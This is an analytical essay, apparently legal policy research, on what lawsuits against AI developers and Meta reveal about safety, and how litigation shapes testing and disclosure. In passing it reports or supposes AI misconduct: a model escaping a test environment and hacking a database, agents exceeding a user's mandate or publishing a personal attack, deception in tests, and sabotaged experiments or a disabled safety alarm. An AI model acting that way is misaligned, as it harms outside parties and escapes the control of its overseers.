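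Police departments can learn from lawsuits when they review them systematically. *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012) looks at five that did, and they benefited in much the same way as the hospitals. They heard about alleged misconduct that nobody had reported through other channels, and the court files were sometimes more thorough than their internal investigations.

Schwartz's studies show what organizations did with information from lawsuits, but not whether this reduced injuries. The hospital findings also rely on people describing the value of their own work. But the hospitals differed enough from the police to suggest that the effect of this information depends heavily on whether anyone has the job of using it.

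An AI developer has an advantage over both because it may already have the full conversation, but it usually doesn't know what happened to the user afterward. OpenAI could see from its records that ChatGPT had told Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help, but not that he had died. A complaint connects a conversation to its outcome, and engineers can then look for the same pattern in other conversations.

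OpenAI may have learned less from the Raine complaint than everyone else did. The company wrote that it had learned "over time" that its safeguards could weaken in long chats, so it apparently already knew about the general problem. Hospitals in Schwartz's survey often learned of errors they had missed, whereas OpenAI may mainly have needed a stronger reason to fix, or at least disclose, a problem it had found.

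### A comparison that could settle it

The best evidence would come from comparing sued developers with developers that had not been sued, over the same months. Researchers could run a fixed set of long conversations about self-harm through each chatbot every month and record how often it gave a dangerous answer.

Suppose a developer's failure rate falls from 20% to 8% in the six months after someone sues it, while the rate at developers nobody has sued falls from 18% to 12%. The first developer improved by 12 percentage points and the others by six. Press coverage, new laws and better models could explain the six-point improvement they share, and the lawsuit might explain the first developer's additional six points.

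Meta allows a rough version of this comparison. It was fighting large lawsuits over social media, but the pressure over its chatbots seems to have come mostly from officials and from a Reuters report that its internal guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Nolan reports that in October 2025 Meta also announced parental controls that would let parents block its AI characters. They were due in early 2026, several months after OpenAI's. This suggests that a company may add such controls without an injury suit over its chatbot, though perhaps more slowly.

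The comparison has problems even with better data. Plaintiffs choose to sue companies with many users and reports of serious harm, and reporters and regulators are likely to pursue the same companies. Other developers, such as Meta, could read the Raines' complaint against OpenAI, and if the suit made every developer more careful, comparing them would understate its effect. There are also very few companies to compare. The FTC's inquiry covered only seven, and two were Meta and its subsidiary Instagram.

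Researchers could avoid some of these problems by comparing different faults within one company. The Raines' suit concerned suicide, but on the day they filed it, OpenAI also promised to stop ChatGPT from encouraging delusions, such as a sleepless user's belief that he is invincible. The company was under the same general pressure over both faults. If it fixed the fault in the lawsuit much sooner, and both were about equally hard to fix, that would be fairly good evidence that the suit mattered.

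The most direct evidence is probably in OpenAI's files. Product schedules from the summer of 2025 would show when, before the Raines sued, the company had planned to release parental controls. Emails from the week after the lawsuit was filed might show who moved the date and why. The Raines' lawyers could ask for these documents in discovery, though the documents may never become public.

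## Whether a ruling on an old model applies to a new one

Most AI verdicts will concern a model that the developer has since altered or withdrawn. Such a verdict can still guide developers if the court's reasoning also applies to newer models. Broader reasoning is more likely to apply to them, but it gives engineers less specific guidance.

### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) separates laws by when someone decides what they require. With a rule, officials decide before anyone acts. For example, they might require chatbots to check for signs of suicidal intent every 50 messages. With a standard such as reasonable care, a court decides afterward whether checking every 50 messages was enough.

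Writing a rule takes more effort than writing a standard, because officials have to work out the right answer in advance. But a standard is harder to use, because every company has to predict what a court will think, and the court then has to work out the answer itself. Kaplow also expects people to follow rules more closely, because it is easier to find out what a rule requires. The choice between them therefore depends partly on how many decisions the law will govern.

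Suppose officials would have to spend $20 million to work out how developers should test for a certain fault. Developers would then spend $100,000 per model on legal advice to follow the resulting rule, compared with $2 million to predict what a court would require under a standard. The rule would save $1.9 million per model, so it would recover its initial cost after 11 models. If five developers each release three models before the rule goes out of date, it covers 15 models and is worth writing. If they release only one each, the standard is cheaper. Standards are therefore more attractive when rules go out of date quickly, although this example leaves out what courts spend applying standards.

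A standard also continues to apply after changes that make a rule pointless. A rule requiring a check every 50 messages makes no sense for an agent that works for days without sending one, but the agent's developer still has to take reasonable care.

Courts gradually add detail to a legal standard such as "reasonable care". If a state's highest court held that reasonable care includes testing safeguards in long conversations, developers there could treat that holding much like a rule. It would help an engineer more than the words "reasonable care", but it would go out of date sooner. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from when it gets its detail. Precedents also vary in how detailed they are, and some contain both a specific instruction and a general principle.

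### The tugs without radios

The best-known American example is *The T.J. Hooper*. On March 7, 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia, each towing three coal barges north. A storm hit them off New Jersey on March 9, and the last barge in each tow sank the next day. Four other tugs that had set out at about the same time took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater on March 8. Three of their captains testified that they had received weather reports by radio. The radios on the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* belonged to those tugs' captains and barely worked.

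A federal statute required radios only on steamers carrying 50 or more people. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge nevertheless held a tug owner liable (Coxe, 1931). He wrote that the standard for a seaworthy vessel changes with knowledge and equipment, and he found that radio use had become almost universal. One captain had testified that 90% of coastal tugs had a radio.

The owner appealed and lost again on July 21, 1932, more than four years after the barges sank. But Hand (1932), writing for the appeals court, disagreed with Coxe about what other tugs did. Only one company supplied its tugs with radios, and the rest left radios to their crews. If reasonable care had meant doing what the industry usually did, the owner would probably have won.

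Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. In the passage reproduced in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, he reasoned that a suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection to the barges. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". He added that some precautions are so important that a company has no excuse for omitting them, even if every other company omits them too. He did not need to rely on that point, because some tugs carried radios and he could side with their operators.

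The specific lesson, that a coastal tug should carry a working radio, was still useful in 1932 because tugs still relied on radio for weather reports. An AI ruling that took as long would be unlikely to still be useful when it was issued.

The general principle, that industry custom does not settle what care is due, has lasted much longer because it is not specific to radios. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a page on a legal research site, lists 67 citations of the case in the last 25 years, including in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill litigation and a 2023 suit against Caterpillar. A Vermont court cited it alongside a decision that eye doctors could be negligent for not testing younger patients for glaucoma, even though their profession did not routinely do so.

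*The T.J. Hooper* could also guide frontier developers. If one developer tests its safeguards in conversations of 500 messages and the others stop at 20, the others can't defend themselves just by pointing out that 20 is the industry norm. They should ask whether the longer test is affordable and works. But they can't learn from the ruling whether 500 messages is enough.

### What carries over from *Garcia*

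Two trial courts ruled on chatbots in the same week of May 2025, and parts of their rulings will probably last much longer than others. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Megan Garcia's claims over her son's death proceed, including product liability and negligence. She was ruling on motions to dismiss, so she did not decide whether Character.AI was defective.

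The company argued that its app was a service. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, so people have lost suits blaming a video game's story for a killing. Conway separated the app's design from what the characters said. She relied partly on a Florida trial court's decision in a suit against Lyft, in which someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver. That court treated Lyft's app as a product because the complaint was about its design.

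Garcia made similar complaints about design. She alleged that Character.AI did not verify users' ages, gave them no way to filter out indecent content, and programmed its characters to imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects like these.

On negligence, Conway rejected Garcia's argument that the company's control over its app gave it the kind of duty a hospital owes a patient in its custody. But she found a basis for a duty of care in a 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision in a suit against a power company. Under that decision, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the founders knew about the risks, partly because Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot they built there, citing its safety policies.

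Neither holding depends on which language model Character.AI used. If the company replaced the model but still did not check ages, another family could make the same claim. Developers can learn from the order that certain design choices may lead to a trial and that known risks can create a duty, but they can't learn what kind of age check would have been good enough.

Conway's order is more vulnerable to a change in the law than to a change in the technology. She said she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. If a higher court decided that it was, some of Garcia's theories might fail for every chatbot, old or new. The order also does not bind other courts.

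### What carries over from *Walters*

The ruling in *Walters v. OpenAI* depended much more on the version of ChatGPT involved. According to the ABA Journal, a journalist repeatedly asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarize a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from the group. The journalist realized within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made this up, but Walters still sued OpenAI for defamation. Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

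*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists three independent reasons for the ruling: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had not shown any recoverable damages.

The first reason depended largely on warnings. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the journalist knew from experience that it produced made-up information. According to the think tank AEI, he also saw warnings in the chat that ChatGPT could not access the internet or open the complaint, and had no information about the period when the suit was filed. ChatGPT can now search the web, so a user today may not get those warnings and may have more reason to believe the answer. A developer could rely on this part of the ruling only if its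 own users had similar reasons for doubt.

Cason's reasoning about fault also depends partly on industry practice at the time. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) explains that an expert for OpenAI testified that its efforts to prevent errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut this. He also gave no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. The same precautions could now be well behind those of other companies.

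Goldman, a law professor, worries that OpenAI is so large that it effectively sets the industry standard and will always meet it, while smaller companies may struggle to. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can find that even the industry's leaders did too little, which partly addresses this concern. But a plaintiff would still need to identify a precaution the company should have taken. Walters did not identify one, whereas the owners of the lost coal in *The T.J. Hooper* pointed to radios.

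One part of Cason's reasoning applies to any model that makes mistakes. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes invent facts. Cason rejected this argument because it would make even a careful developer liable for every mistake. Developers of later models can cite this reasoning, although no other court has to accept it.

The damages ruling would also apply to any technology, but it offers no lessons about AI. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual harm, and he could not recover punitive damages because he had not asked for a retraction. Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it gives only limited insight into when developers might be liable.

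Rulings against developers may generally stay useful longer than rulings in their favor. Safeguards tend to get better and cheaper, so if omitting one was careless in 2024, it will usually be careless in 2027 too, provided that newer models have the same fault. Precautions that were adequate in 2024 may no longer be by then.

### Proving what an old model did

A court can rule usefully on an old model only if the parties can show how the model behaved and what the developer could have done differently.

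In design cases, most American courts ask what safer design was feasible when the company sold the product. This protects companies from hindsight, but it also makes a verdict less informative about newer models. A jury might find that no affordable filter could have caught a dangerous answer in 2024, even if every developer has one by the trial. The date of sale is also unclear for a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers. A subscriber might have signed up in January, received an updated model in March and been hurt in June. The plaintiff would probably argue for June, when more safeguards were available.

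In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) wants courts to treat chat logs as the main evidence in cases about AI agents, and would make logging part of a developer's duty of care. Logs can show what the model said, but not whether a different design would have prevented the harm.

To find out whether a filter would have helped prevent the harm, an expert would want to rerun the conversation many times, because the same model can answer the same message differently each time. Suppose the original system gives a dangerous answer in 60 of 1,000 attempts, and adding the filter reduces this to six. That would be good evidence that the filter would have made the harm much less likely.

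Besides the model itself, the expert would need the system prompt, the safety filters and any stored memories of the user, all as they were on the day of the conversation. The system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that developers usually put before the user's messages, and they can change it without changing the model's name. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, and it can withdraw a model from public use without deleting it. But the company may not expect a lawsuit until months after the conversation, and by then it may have overwritten some of this evidence.

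If the parties can't recreate the system, a verdict may establish that ChatGPT encouraged a user's delusion but not why. Developers of later models would then have trouble telling whether their models share the cause.

As noted in the discussion of OpenAI's parental controls, federal courts generally bar evidence of later fixes as proof of negligence or a defect. The rule exists so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. But it may keep jurors from hearing how an old model compares with its safer successor, which is what engineers would find most useful in judging whether the old model could have been safer.

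A plaintiff can still often use a later fix to show that a safer design was feasible, if the company denies that one was. In *Torre v. Harris-Seybold* (1980), a Massachusetts case that cites Hand, the jury could consider a later machine for a similar purpose. The federal rule also covers only fixes made after the plaintiff's injury. OpenAI launched its parental controls in September 2025, so someone hurt that November could use them as evidence more freely than the parents of Adam Raine, who died in April. Plaintiffs can usually point to safeguards that competitors had at the time, much as both courts in *The T.J. Hooper* considered what the other tugs had done.

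### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks the main advantage of negligence law for frontier AI is that it is general. The same model can write software, advise a patient or negotiate a sale, and its developer may soon add abilities that nobody had in mind when an earlier court ruled. More specialized kinds of liability rest on assumptions that often don't hold for such models.

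Product liability normally requires a company to have sold or distributed something. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's online database. Nobody had bought that model, so a ruling that chatbots are products would be little help to the hacked company. A general duty to take reasonable care can cover a company's internal use of a model, weak security that lets someone steal a model, and the release of a model that anyone can download.

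Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence accounts better for a model's benefits to other people. A model that finds flaws in software can help both hackers and the people defending against them. Under strict liability, its developer might have to pay for the hacks without being paid for most of the attacks the model prevented, so the developer might withhold a model that does more good than harm. Under negligence, a court deciding whether the developer took reasonable care can consider both the good and the harm.

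But current negligence law also has gaps. Outside narrow circumstances, it does not require companies to take care not to cause purely financial loss or emotional distress. If a badly tested sales agent defrauded a customer, the customer might have no claim against the developer. If a model repeatedly broke into a database without damaging it, the owner might be unable to recover the cost of investigating the break-ins.

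Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill these gaps by borrowing from other areas of law. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents whose acts would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them. He finds some support in a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which let a negligent supervision claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The court stressed that the bank knew, or should have known, that this employee was a particular risk. Researchers have already seen models deceive people in tests, so a developer would struggle to argue that its agent's fraud was unforeseeable.

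This is a good argument that negligence law can keep up with new models. It doesn't solve the problem Kaplow identified, because developers would still have to predict what reasonable care means for each new kind of system. Ramakrishnan himself thinks tort law is not enough and that frontier AI urgently needs regulation in advance.

### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan's other proposal, a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", would help plaintiffs who cannot recreate an old model. Normally, a plaintiff in a negligence case has to offer evidence of what the developer did wrong. Under this doctrine, a plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Encouraging a teenager's suicide would qualify, as would agreeing with an obviously psychotic user that his mother was plotting to kill him. The plaintiff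 would still have to prove that this behavior caused the injury.

Courts already allow similar shortcuts. A negligence plaintiff can sometimes use the accident itself as evidence of negligence, if that kind of accident usually happens because someone was careless. Many states also accept a product's obvious malfunction as evidence that it was defective.

Judges would have to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests asking whether the behavior would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person had done it, whether it violated clear expectations of safety, or whether it went against the developer's specific intentions. None of these tests is specific to a particular technology, so they could apply to agents as easily as to chatbots. A log might often be enough to show the malfunction, even if the developer had retired the model and rewritten its system prompt.

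The doctrine would also reduce the need for expert witnesses, who may be hard to find. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them and may still own shares in those companies. Independent testing groups depend on the same companies for access to the models.

However, a jury that found a developer careless based only on a transcript would not have to identify the test or safeguard the developer should have used. The doctrine could therefore strengthen the incentive to take care while giving engineers less information. Ramakrishnan mentions a stronger version that might partly avoid this problem, in which the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. The developer would then have a strong reason to present its test results and safety decisions at trial, where competitors could learn from them.

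In its weaker form, the doctrine need not conflict with Cason's view that mistakes alone do not prove negligence, because it would allow the jury to infer carelessness but not require it to. The developer could still win by persuading the jury that the failure happened despite reasonable care.

### Applying a chatbot ruling to an agent

The best evidence on whether AI precedents last would come from later courts applying early chatbot rulings to a different kind of system. Yao, a scholar, has used facts based on *Garcia* to develop a theory of liability for agents, but a judge may see the connection between *Garcia* and agents differently.

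One incident that Yao describes would be a good test. A man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. If he sued the developer, he could cite *Garcia* to argue that the agent was a product and that its release created a foreseeable risk. But *Garcia* concerned a death, and courts are much less willing to award damages for purely financial loss, so he might also need the broader duty that Ramakrishnan proposes.

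In the other incident, a volunteer who maintained software rejected code written by an AI agent, and the agent reportedly published a personal attack on him. If he sued the agent's developer for defamation, the developer could cite Cason's reasoning that a developer is not negligent merely because its model makes mistakes. The part of *Walters* about warnings would help the developer much less, because although it may have warned the person who set up the agent, people who read the post would not necessarily have seen any warning.

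Yao notes that a California statute, AB 316, already prevents a company that developed or used any AI system from defending itself simply by saying that the system acted autonomously.

Researchers could track every decision that cites *Garcia* or *Walters* and record what kind of system it concerned, which part of the earlier ruling the judge discussed, and whether the judge followed it. If judges apply Conway's reasoning about foreseeable risk to agents, developers can learn from chatbot cases when designing other systems. But developers of each new kind of AI will have to wait for their own rulings if judges keep declining to follow those cases because agents do more than talk.

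## Which AI harms reach court, and what lawsuits do to disclosure

Even if courts ruled within weeks, they would hear only the disputes that people brought and did not settle, which are a poor sample of what goes wrong with AI.

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, examined 559 American federal court opinions in which AI was part of the dispute. In 217 of them, AI was only a tool that someone had used in the lawsuit, for instance to write a filing. The other 342 differ a lot from the records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms:

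| Subject | Share of opinions | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property (or the nearest incident category) | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 6.4% | 14.9% |
| Safety failures and limitations of AI systems | No clear counterpart | 26.4% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | No clear counterpart | 8.5% |

The comparison is rough because the two sets of categories do not match exactly, and because Yu and Hutson did not search state courts, where the main ChatGPT injury suits are. Still, it is plausible that, as they argue, a harm reaches court if an existing law recognizes it, regardless of how much damage AI did. Writers can sue under copyright law, and people in Illinois can sue under a biometric privacy statute if a company scans their faces without consent. Someone misled by AI-written propaganda usually has no comparable law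 to sue under.

A legal defense can also end a case before the court examines what the AI system did. In *Force v. Facebook*, the plaintiffs argued that Facebook's algorithm had promoted content linked to terrorist attacks. Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post. A federal appeals court held that it barred the claims, so the court never considered whether the algorithm had contributed to any harm.

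### Clear cases settle

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the cases that reach trial are unrepresentative because people tend to settle the ones they can predict. Their model, as Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, describe it, arranges cases by how far the defendant fell short of the legal standard. Each side estimates where its case lies, with some error, and they go to trial if

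P_p − P_d > (C − S) ÷ J

P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win. C is what a trial would cost the two sides together, S is what settling would cost them, and J is the damages.

Suppose a family sues a developer for $10 million. A trial would cost the two sides a total of $2 million and settling would cost $200,000, so they go to trial only if the family's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 18 percentage points higher than the developer's. In a close case, a modest disagreement about how careful the developer was might lead the family to put that chance at 50% and the developer to put it at 16%, so they go to trial. If the developer was plainly careless, the same disagreement might produce estimates of 99.9% and 97.7%, so they settle.

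A developer that released a chatbot despite explicit warnings from its testers is therefore less likely to face a jury than one whose testing was arguably good enough. This has some benefit for safety, because other developers can learn more about how much care the law requires from a verdict in a close case than from one in a clear case, but the public may learn the least about the most serious failures.

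Developers also usually have more to lose than any one plaintiff can gain, because a defeat makes every similar suit more expensive to settle. If losing the close case would cost the developer $30 million in total, the developer expects to lose $4.8 million and the family expects to win $5 million. The $200,000 gap is much less than the $1.8 million the two sides would save by settling, so now the close case settles too. Developers will therefore mostly fight cases they are confident of winning.

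The early chatbot cases fit this pattern. OpenAI fought Mark Walters' weak defamation claim and won, while Character Technologies settled with Megan Garcia. Two cases prove little, but Klerman and Lee report that many studies confirm that tried cases are not a random sample. They also report that tests have partly confirmed the prediction about unequal stakes. Priest and Klein's best-known prediction, that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of trials, has less empirical support.

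### What stays private

Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026), the court documents did not disclose the terms. Another developer reading those documents could not tell whether the companies had promised to change anything.

Settlements can also narrow a case that reaches a jury. Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026) reports that Snap settled confidentially a week before the first social media addiction trial, and TikTok settled hours before jury selection. According to Fortune (2026), the jury later found Meta and Google negligent and awarded damages of $4.2 million against Meta. Because of the settlements, the jury did not have to decide whether TikTok or Snap had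 designed their products negligently.

Meta's August 2026 settlement with 52 attorneys general was much more informative. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion. The company must also limit teenagers' use at night, hide their like counts by default and offer them a non-personalized feed. An engineer at another company could copy much of that list. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and internal documents, but its reports will apparently stay confidential, so outsiders may not find out whether the changes work.

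Many companies' terms of service require disputes to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. The hearings are usually closed, and the result sets no precedent. An arbitration clause generally binds only people who accepted it, so someone who never agreed to the terms could still sue if the model injured them.

Other harms are too small for anyone to sue over alone. If an AI shopping agent overcharged a million people by $20 each, the losses would total $20 million, but no lawyer would take a single $20 claim. A class action could combine the claims, unless the company's arbitration clause ruled that out. Courts also require the claims in a class action to be similar enough to decide together. Yu and Hutson note that this is a problem for victims of algorithmic discrimination, whose experiences may differ a lot.

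Liability is also unclear when AI systems cross national borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice, the local company might be liable, but it is unsettled whether the American developer would be, even though that developer may be best able to fix the fault.

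### Dangers with nobody to sue

If an AI agent helping to run a water treatment plant switches off an alarm to meet a production target, and an operator happens to notice before anyone is hurt, nobody has a negligence claim. If the same model contaminates another town's water a year later, that town's lawyers may discover the first incident and use it to show that the developer knew of the danger. The lawsuit would then make the first incident public, but only after an injury that earlier disclosure could have helped prevent. A state attorney general might act sooner, but probably only if the developer had made misleading safety claims.

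A failure inside a laboratory, such as a model sabotaging its developer's experiments, usually harms only the developer, so a court will probably never hear of it. If a model escapes and hacks an outsider, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026, the victim may have a claim, though current negligence law may not cover the cost of investigating the break-in.

Investors could bring some of these failures to court. Yu and Hutson found about 14 opinions involving claims of securities fraud or misleading statements about what a company's AI could do. If a publicly traded developer had assured investors that it could contain its models, and its share price fell when they learned otherwise, they might be able to sue even if the model had injured nobody. But the news would cause the price to fall, so the public would usually know about the failure before the lawsuit began. The suit could still reveal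 what the company had known and when.

If a catastrophe would cost more than the developer owns, a court could warn of it only through earlier lawsuits over smaller accidents, as in Weil's proposal, because a ruling after the catastrophe would come too late.

A pending lawsuit could make a second catastrophe more likely. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer facing damages it cannot pay may "gamble for resurrection", taking large risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Suppose a developer with $50 billion of assets could rush out a model that has a 20% chance of earning $100 billion and an 80% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Without a lawsuit, the owners would refuse, because the gamble would cut the company's expected value from $50 billion to $30 billion. But if the company expects to owe $80 billion in damages in a few years, the owners will be left with nothing unless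 they gamble, and the gamble is worth $14 billion to them on average.

Slow litigation gives such a company more time to gamble. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law reduces this problem somewhat, because the company might still persuade a jury that it had been careful, and reckless behavior in the meantime would hurt its chances.

Tran uses the compensation schemes for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries as models, some of which pool money from many sources. A similar fund for AI could pay victims even if the developer were bankrupt or in another country. But if the fund paid regardless of fault, developers would learn little about safety unless someone were also assigned to investigate. Tran also questions whether public money should cover private AI risks when the public benefit is less clear than for vaccines.

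### When finding a risk creates evidence

Courts do not hear about many dangers. Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits can also discourage developers from finding dangers or telling anyone about them.

If a developer tests for a danger and finds one, its report could help an injured person prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew about the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. A developer that never ran the test has no such report, though it also can't cite the test as proof of reasonable care. But Ramakrishnan thinks that a thorough record also gives plaintiffs' lawyers more to attack.

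Yu and Hutson describe a case from the litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers in which Uber's software had rated a ride as high-risk, but the company neither warned the passenger nor reassigned the driver. A company that had never tried to predict assaults would have had no such rating to explain.

This could deter a developer from running a worthwhile test. Suppose, for example, that a model has a 50% chance of having a certain fault, and the fault has a 20% chance of causing $50 million of harm. A $1 million test would find the fault, and a $2 million repair would reduce the chance of harm to 5%.

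| Choice | Average cost to society | Average cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Do not test | $5 million | $5 million |
| Test, and repair any fault | $3.25 million | $5.75 million |

The developer's cost is higher in the second row because this example assumes a jury will add $100 million in punitive damages if a fault the developer knew about still causes harm. Testing would save society $1.75 million on average, but the developer saves $750,000 by not testing.

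A jury might well go easy on a developer that found a fault and tried to repair it, so the argument is most convincing for dangers that developers do not know how to fix, or that would be very expensive to fix. Unfortunately, these are probably the dangers that other researchers most need to hear about.

Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test their products and report what they find. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for frontier AI because regulation is weaker and because so much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. Society depends on them to discover risks that nobody yet understands well. He concludes that governing frontier AI through liability alone is "in certain respects perverse".

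Strict liability would not solve this problem. Evidence of what a developer knew could still lead to punitive damages, and evidence that its model caused the harm would damage its defense even more. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to release a model that could help hackers. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may show that a hacker used it. If it lets anyone download the model, victims will find this much harder to prove, so release may carry less legal risk even though it is more dangerous. Under negligence, a jury might still find the release itself careless.

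### What lawsuits have uncovered about Meta

The best evidence on both sides comes from the social media lawsuits. In the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, Judge Yvonne Williams described messages that Meta researchers wrote between November 2022 and July 2023, just after the federal courts grouped the social media suits. Some researchers relayed advice from Meta's lawyers to remove findings that showed the company knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those findings. Other messages described the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the lawsuits.

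If that is accurate, Meta's lawyers were doing just what Ramakrishnan's argument predicts.

The law normally keeps clients' communications with their lawyers confidential, so that clients will be candid and lawyers can talk them out of breaking the law. Williams ordered Meta to hand over the messages under an exception for legal advice that furthers crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause and did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

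Other courts have not clearly endorsed her reasoning. A federal judge in California found that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July 2026 the District's appeals court declined to overturn Williams' ruling, but only because she had made no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had filed a brief urging reversal.

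But the public knows about the lawyers' advice only because of a lawsuit. The District's lawyers noticed the messages among documents Meta had handed over in discovery, and Meta then tried to take them back.

The states' federal case against Meta produced much more. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quoted a 2019 Meta presentation that found "addiction is common on IG [Instagram]". One employee had written that "our product exploits weaknesses in the human psychology". In 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Congress he did not believe the research suggested Meta's products were addictive. Gonzalez Rogers left a jury to decide whether Meta had deceived the public, but she refused to seal the business information she cited.

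Meta seems very unlikely to have volunteered these documents to a safety database. Their exposure may also have put pressure on the company. Meta settled one day after lawyers questioned Mosseri in court about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teenagers' safety, according to Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*.

The documents took a long time to come out, though. The 2019 presentation was about seven years old when Gonzalez Rogers quoted it, and a seven-year-old test of an AI model would be of little use for assessing current models.

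Some information comes out before discovery begins. The Raines' complaint, filed 15 months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week so that it could launch a day before Google. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly.

Ramakrishnan accepts that lawsuits can uncover dangers, and cites research finding that private lawyers' investigations have helped start car recalls. Lawsuits can do this and still discourage companies from recording dangers. Discovery can expose only what someone has written down, and a company gains more by not creating damaging documents as lawyers get better at finding them.

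Lawsuits did not completely stop Meta from studying the problem. Gonzalez Rogers also quoted a 2023 presentation, which reported that 56% of the teenagers surveyed on Instagram had difficulty managing their time on social media. Teenagers who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app, so Meta had a commercial reason to keep studying compulsive use. An AI developer has much less commercial reason to investigate whether its model might one day help someone build a biological weapon, so fear of lawsuits could do more to discourage that research.

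### Protecting safety research without abandoning victims

Legislators could make safety reports privileged, meaning that plaintiffs could not use them in court. In the testing example, testing would again cost the developer $3.25 million on average, so it would choose to test. But people injured by the model could not use the report to prove what the developer knew, so they would lose their punitive damages. If the report was their only proof of carelessness, they might lose the whole case. The developer would then have less reason to repair the fault it had found.

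A narrower privilege would probably be better. It could protect a report that a developer sent to an outside safety body, but not the underlying test results or conversation logs. Victims could still use that original evidence to prove their cases. Developers would get less protection, and some would still prefer not to test. Courts would also have to stop companies from sending every embarrassing document to the safety body to hide it.

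Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider the opposite approach, penalizing developers that do not look for problems. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent experts to investigate that kind of risk. In the testing example, an extra $10 million for failing to test would raise the average cost of not testing to $6 million, so the developer would test. This would cost victims nothing, and they would benefit if the extra money went to them. If it went to the government, the law should make sure that a nearly bankrupt developer paid its victims first.

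Directors who had not hired outside investigators before a catastrophe could also have to pay damages personally. Few could compensate the victims, but the risk of personal liability would give directors a strong reason to hire investigators.

These penalties still depend on someone winning a lawsuit, so a developer could ignore them if it expected that victims would never trace the harm to its model.

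Banning secret settlements would help outsiders learn from the cases that do succeed, but plaintiffs might receive less money or have to wait longer for it, because companies pay partly for silence. Plaintiffs would probably lose less under a ban that covered only information about continuing dangers and let them keep the settlement amount and their personal details private.

Ramakrishnan does not think changes to liability will be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He now wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, because dangerous capabilities are emerging. He also wants independent experts or officials to have the power to check, before anyone is hurt, that developers have done this properly.

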